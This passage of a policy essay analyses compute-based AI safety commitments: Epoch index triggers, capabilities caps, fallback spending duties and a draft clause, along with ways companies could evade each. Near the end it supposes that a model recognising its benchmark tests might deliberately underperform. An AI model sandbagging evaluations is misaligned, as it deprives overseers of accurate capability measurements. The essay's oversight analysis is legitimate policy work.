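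Epoch's 90% ranges for the best models in mid-2026 extend about 3 points either side of the score, which is two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. If the safety share jumped from 6% to 25% at a score of 205, a company at 204 would have a strong reason to dispute the point that would take it to 205, much as Chinese companies clustered around the research threshold that earned a tax cut. A gradual rise avoids this. If the share rose evenly from 6% at 174 to 25% at 205, an error of 3 points would change it by less than 2 percentage points.

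Epoch also recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. The two models that fix the scale may change too. Drafters could protect a commitment against these changes by defining its target relative to named models instead of as a fixed score. For example, a score of 205 is 55 points above GPT-5, which is 2.75 times the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

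Epoch's index doesn't measure danger. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. A model built for hacking is an obvious example, and a commitment could use Epoch's separate cybersecurity index as a second trigger. A high score also doesn't guarantee practical ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

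A government could use the index more cautiously, as one input when it sets the share. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety work. The government would adjust both minimums as it measured what models could do, ideally with some private benchmarks that developers can't train for. The safety minimum is the same as ptd's 25%, but the two minimums together leave at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research.

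The plan requires safety work to be "transparent", so auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, which most definitions of safety work fail to settle. A company that included valuable capabilities research in its safety budget would be giving that research to its rivals.

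### A ceiling on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 and letting the company decide how to use the rest. The cap would take effect on that date regardless of how capable models were, although a government could tighten it as models improved. Audited disclosures would show whether a company had complied.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. The hypothetical company in their proposal starts by using 66% of its compute for capabilities work, 4.4 times the 15% that the cap allows. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15% of the total will equal the amount it originally used for capabilities after about 13 months. From then on, its researchers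 will have the compute they would otherwise have had 13 months earlier, so the cap can delay their work by at most about 13 months. If compute doubled only once a year, the delay could reach 26 months.

A ceiling changes what a company can gain by interpreting the rules loosely. The table compares a ceiling with a floor of 25% of total compute for safety.

| What the company does | Under a 25% floor for safety | Under a 15% ceiling on capabilities |
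|---|---|---|
| Counts misuse filters as safety work | Gets closer to the target | Gains nothing |
| Labels a capabilities experiment as safety research | Gets closer to the target | Makes room for another capabilities experiment |
| Runs capabilities work on a partner's chips, off the books | Gains a little, because the total looks smaller | Gains the full amount |
| Buys more chips to serve customers | Owes more safety work | May do more capabilities work |

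Under the ceiling, safety research earns no credit, so the company has no reason to argue that a spam filter is safety research. The auditor has to decide only what counts as capabilities work, not also what counts as safety research. But the company has at least as much to gain from hiding capabilities work, and probably more, because the ceiling restricts work it badly wants to do.

Even a fairly good audit would leave some room for this. If the remaining error of about 6% means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which would reduce the delay in the calculation above from 13 months to about 10. An error that could eliminate a small safety share would therefore leave most of the cap's effect intact.

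Enforcement is less settled. Dean and Larsen want penalties for false reporting, which would deter a company from reporting 15% while using 40%. Those penalties would not apply to a company that openly reported 40%, and punishing it would take a separate law or an agreement among the companies.

The cap also doesn't guarantee any safety work. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that slows down, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, which is still above their proposed limit. Only 7 of the 46 percentage points this frees go to other research, some of which might have nothing to do with safety. A company could use all 46 to serve customers and would still have slowed down, but the world would benefit less from the extra time. Even a modest minimum for safety research would help.

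Some researchers would limit which models a company may use for AI research, rather than how much compute it may use. Under a deployment lag, a company could use only models that had reached a certain age, as in Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) judge compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a lag build up more slowly. They hold this view loosely, and would push for either policy if it were clearly easier to get adopted.

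### Spending as a fallback

A limit can also end when developers meet a safety standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but not as good as other proposals, partly because a developer could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but still stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki points out that perplexity is also hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining.

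His milestone makes safety a condition for going faster but doesn't oblige anyone to work towards it. Under a fallback spending duty, a developer that couldn't show that its safeguards worked would have to move a stated amount of compute from capabilities research to fixing them, and keep it there until it could show that they worked.

Suppose a company promises that ten skilled attackers, working 50 hours each, will fail to get help with a biological weapon from its new model, but one succeeds after 12 hours. The company would then have to move a fifth of its capabilities compute to the problem within two weeks and keep the model unreleased. Its job logs could be used to check that the compute had moved, and a second round of attacks would test whether this had helped. If the safeguards still failed after three months, the commitment would require a full pause.

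Anthropic voluntarily did something like this when it planned to move engineers to safety work during its training delay. The closest proposal for a legal duty may be the simplest option from Lifland and colleagues, a temporary pause enforced by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. That would stop capabilities research but leave no compute for repairs.

A fallback duty is easier to believe than a promise to pause because it costs less to keep. A developer that would break its promise if pausing cost $6 billion might still move $600 million worth of compute to protect its reputation. The duty would also give capabilities researchers a reason to care about safeguards early, since they would lose chips if the safeguards failed.

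Extra compute won't help much if the safety team has no good experiments to run on it. Tying the safety team's compute to a test result also gives two groups a stake in that result. Capabilities researchers will want an easy test, and a safety team that is short of chips could gain from a failure, so neither group should run the test.

### A model clause

The three designs can be combined. The following clause is written for a company to adopt, though a law could use much of the same language:

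> Each quarter, the company will use at least 10% of its research compute for safety research. This minimum rises by half a percentage point for each point above 175 that its most capable model, released or internal, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score used is the top of the model's 90% range. Research compute is all the compute the company owns or rents, except what serves outside customers or sits idle. Safety research is work on preventing the misuse, theft or loss of control of AI, whose code and results the company publishes within six months. Misuse filters do not count. If an independent evaluator cannot confirm that a model's required safeguards work, the company will, within 14 days, move a fifth of its capabilities compute to fixing them. It will not release the model or train a more capable one until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. An independent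 auditor will check the company's job logs and publish the result within 30 days of the end of each quarter. For any shortfall, the company will pay outside safety researchers twice the cost of the missing compute, from money it has already placed with a trustee. The company may weaken this clause only after 180 days' public notice.

The minimum rises gradually from 10% to 25%, which it reaches at 205 points. It is based on the top of a model's score range, so uncertainty about the score raises the requirement instead of delaying it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, has a range of about 141 to 158, so 158 would count. This would give a company with a poorly tested model a reason to allow more testing.

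The publication rule would keep most valuable capabilities research out of the numerator, but it would also exclude some good safety work. No responsible company would publish a detailed test of whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen, so the company would get no credit for that test. An exception for dangerous results would fix this, but it would also give the company an incentive to classify many results as dangerous.

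The denominator leaves out compute that serves customers, so a company could reduce what it owes by moving research to a customer it sets up. Suppose the company uses 100 units for research and owes 25. If it creates a separate firm, sells that firm access to its models and has it run 20 units' worth of the research, the company owes only 20. To detect this, the auditor would need to know who the large customers are and what they do with the models.

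Measuring every quarter stops a company from putting off the work for years, which the wording of OpenAI's pledge allowed. But if a training run doubles the company's research compute in one quarter, the safety team must double its own compute use within those three months, whether or not it has experiments ready. Letting the company carry a small shortfall into the next quarter would reduce the wasted compute, but would also give it a little room to delay.

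The trigger works only if Epoch keeps publishing the index and the company lets somebody run the benchmarks on its internal models. A model that recognised the tests might also deliberately do badly on them, and nobody outside the company would have sales figures or customer complaints to compare with the score.

The third paragraph doesn't say what the "required safeguards" are. The company's own safety framework would presumably define them, so a company could avoid the duty by requiring very little. A demanding framework would put pressure on an evaluator chosen by the company, because the company loses a fifth of its capabilities compute and a release every time the evaluator withholds confirmation, and it could choose a different evaluator next time. The auditor would face similar pressure. It would be better if a government or an industry body appointed both.

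Nobody can make a company punish itself, but if the company places money with a trustee, the trustee can pay as soon as the auditor reports a shortfall. To deter a shortfall, the payment has to exceed what the company gains from it. If research compute costs $2.5 billion a quarter and the company falls 5 percentage points short, the missing compute is worth $125 million and the payment is twice that, $250 million. A company that expected to gain $400 million by using those chips to finish a model sooner would accept the penalty and carry on.

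The notice period may be the easiest part to get around. The best models gain about 7 points in 180 days at the older rate of progress, so a company could give notice at 198 that it was dropping the clause and no longer be bound by it at 205. At the faster rate of mid-2026, it could do the same by giving notice at 191. Requiring two years' notice would prevent this, but it would also bind the company for that long to any number that turned out to be wrong.
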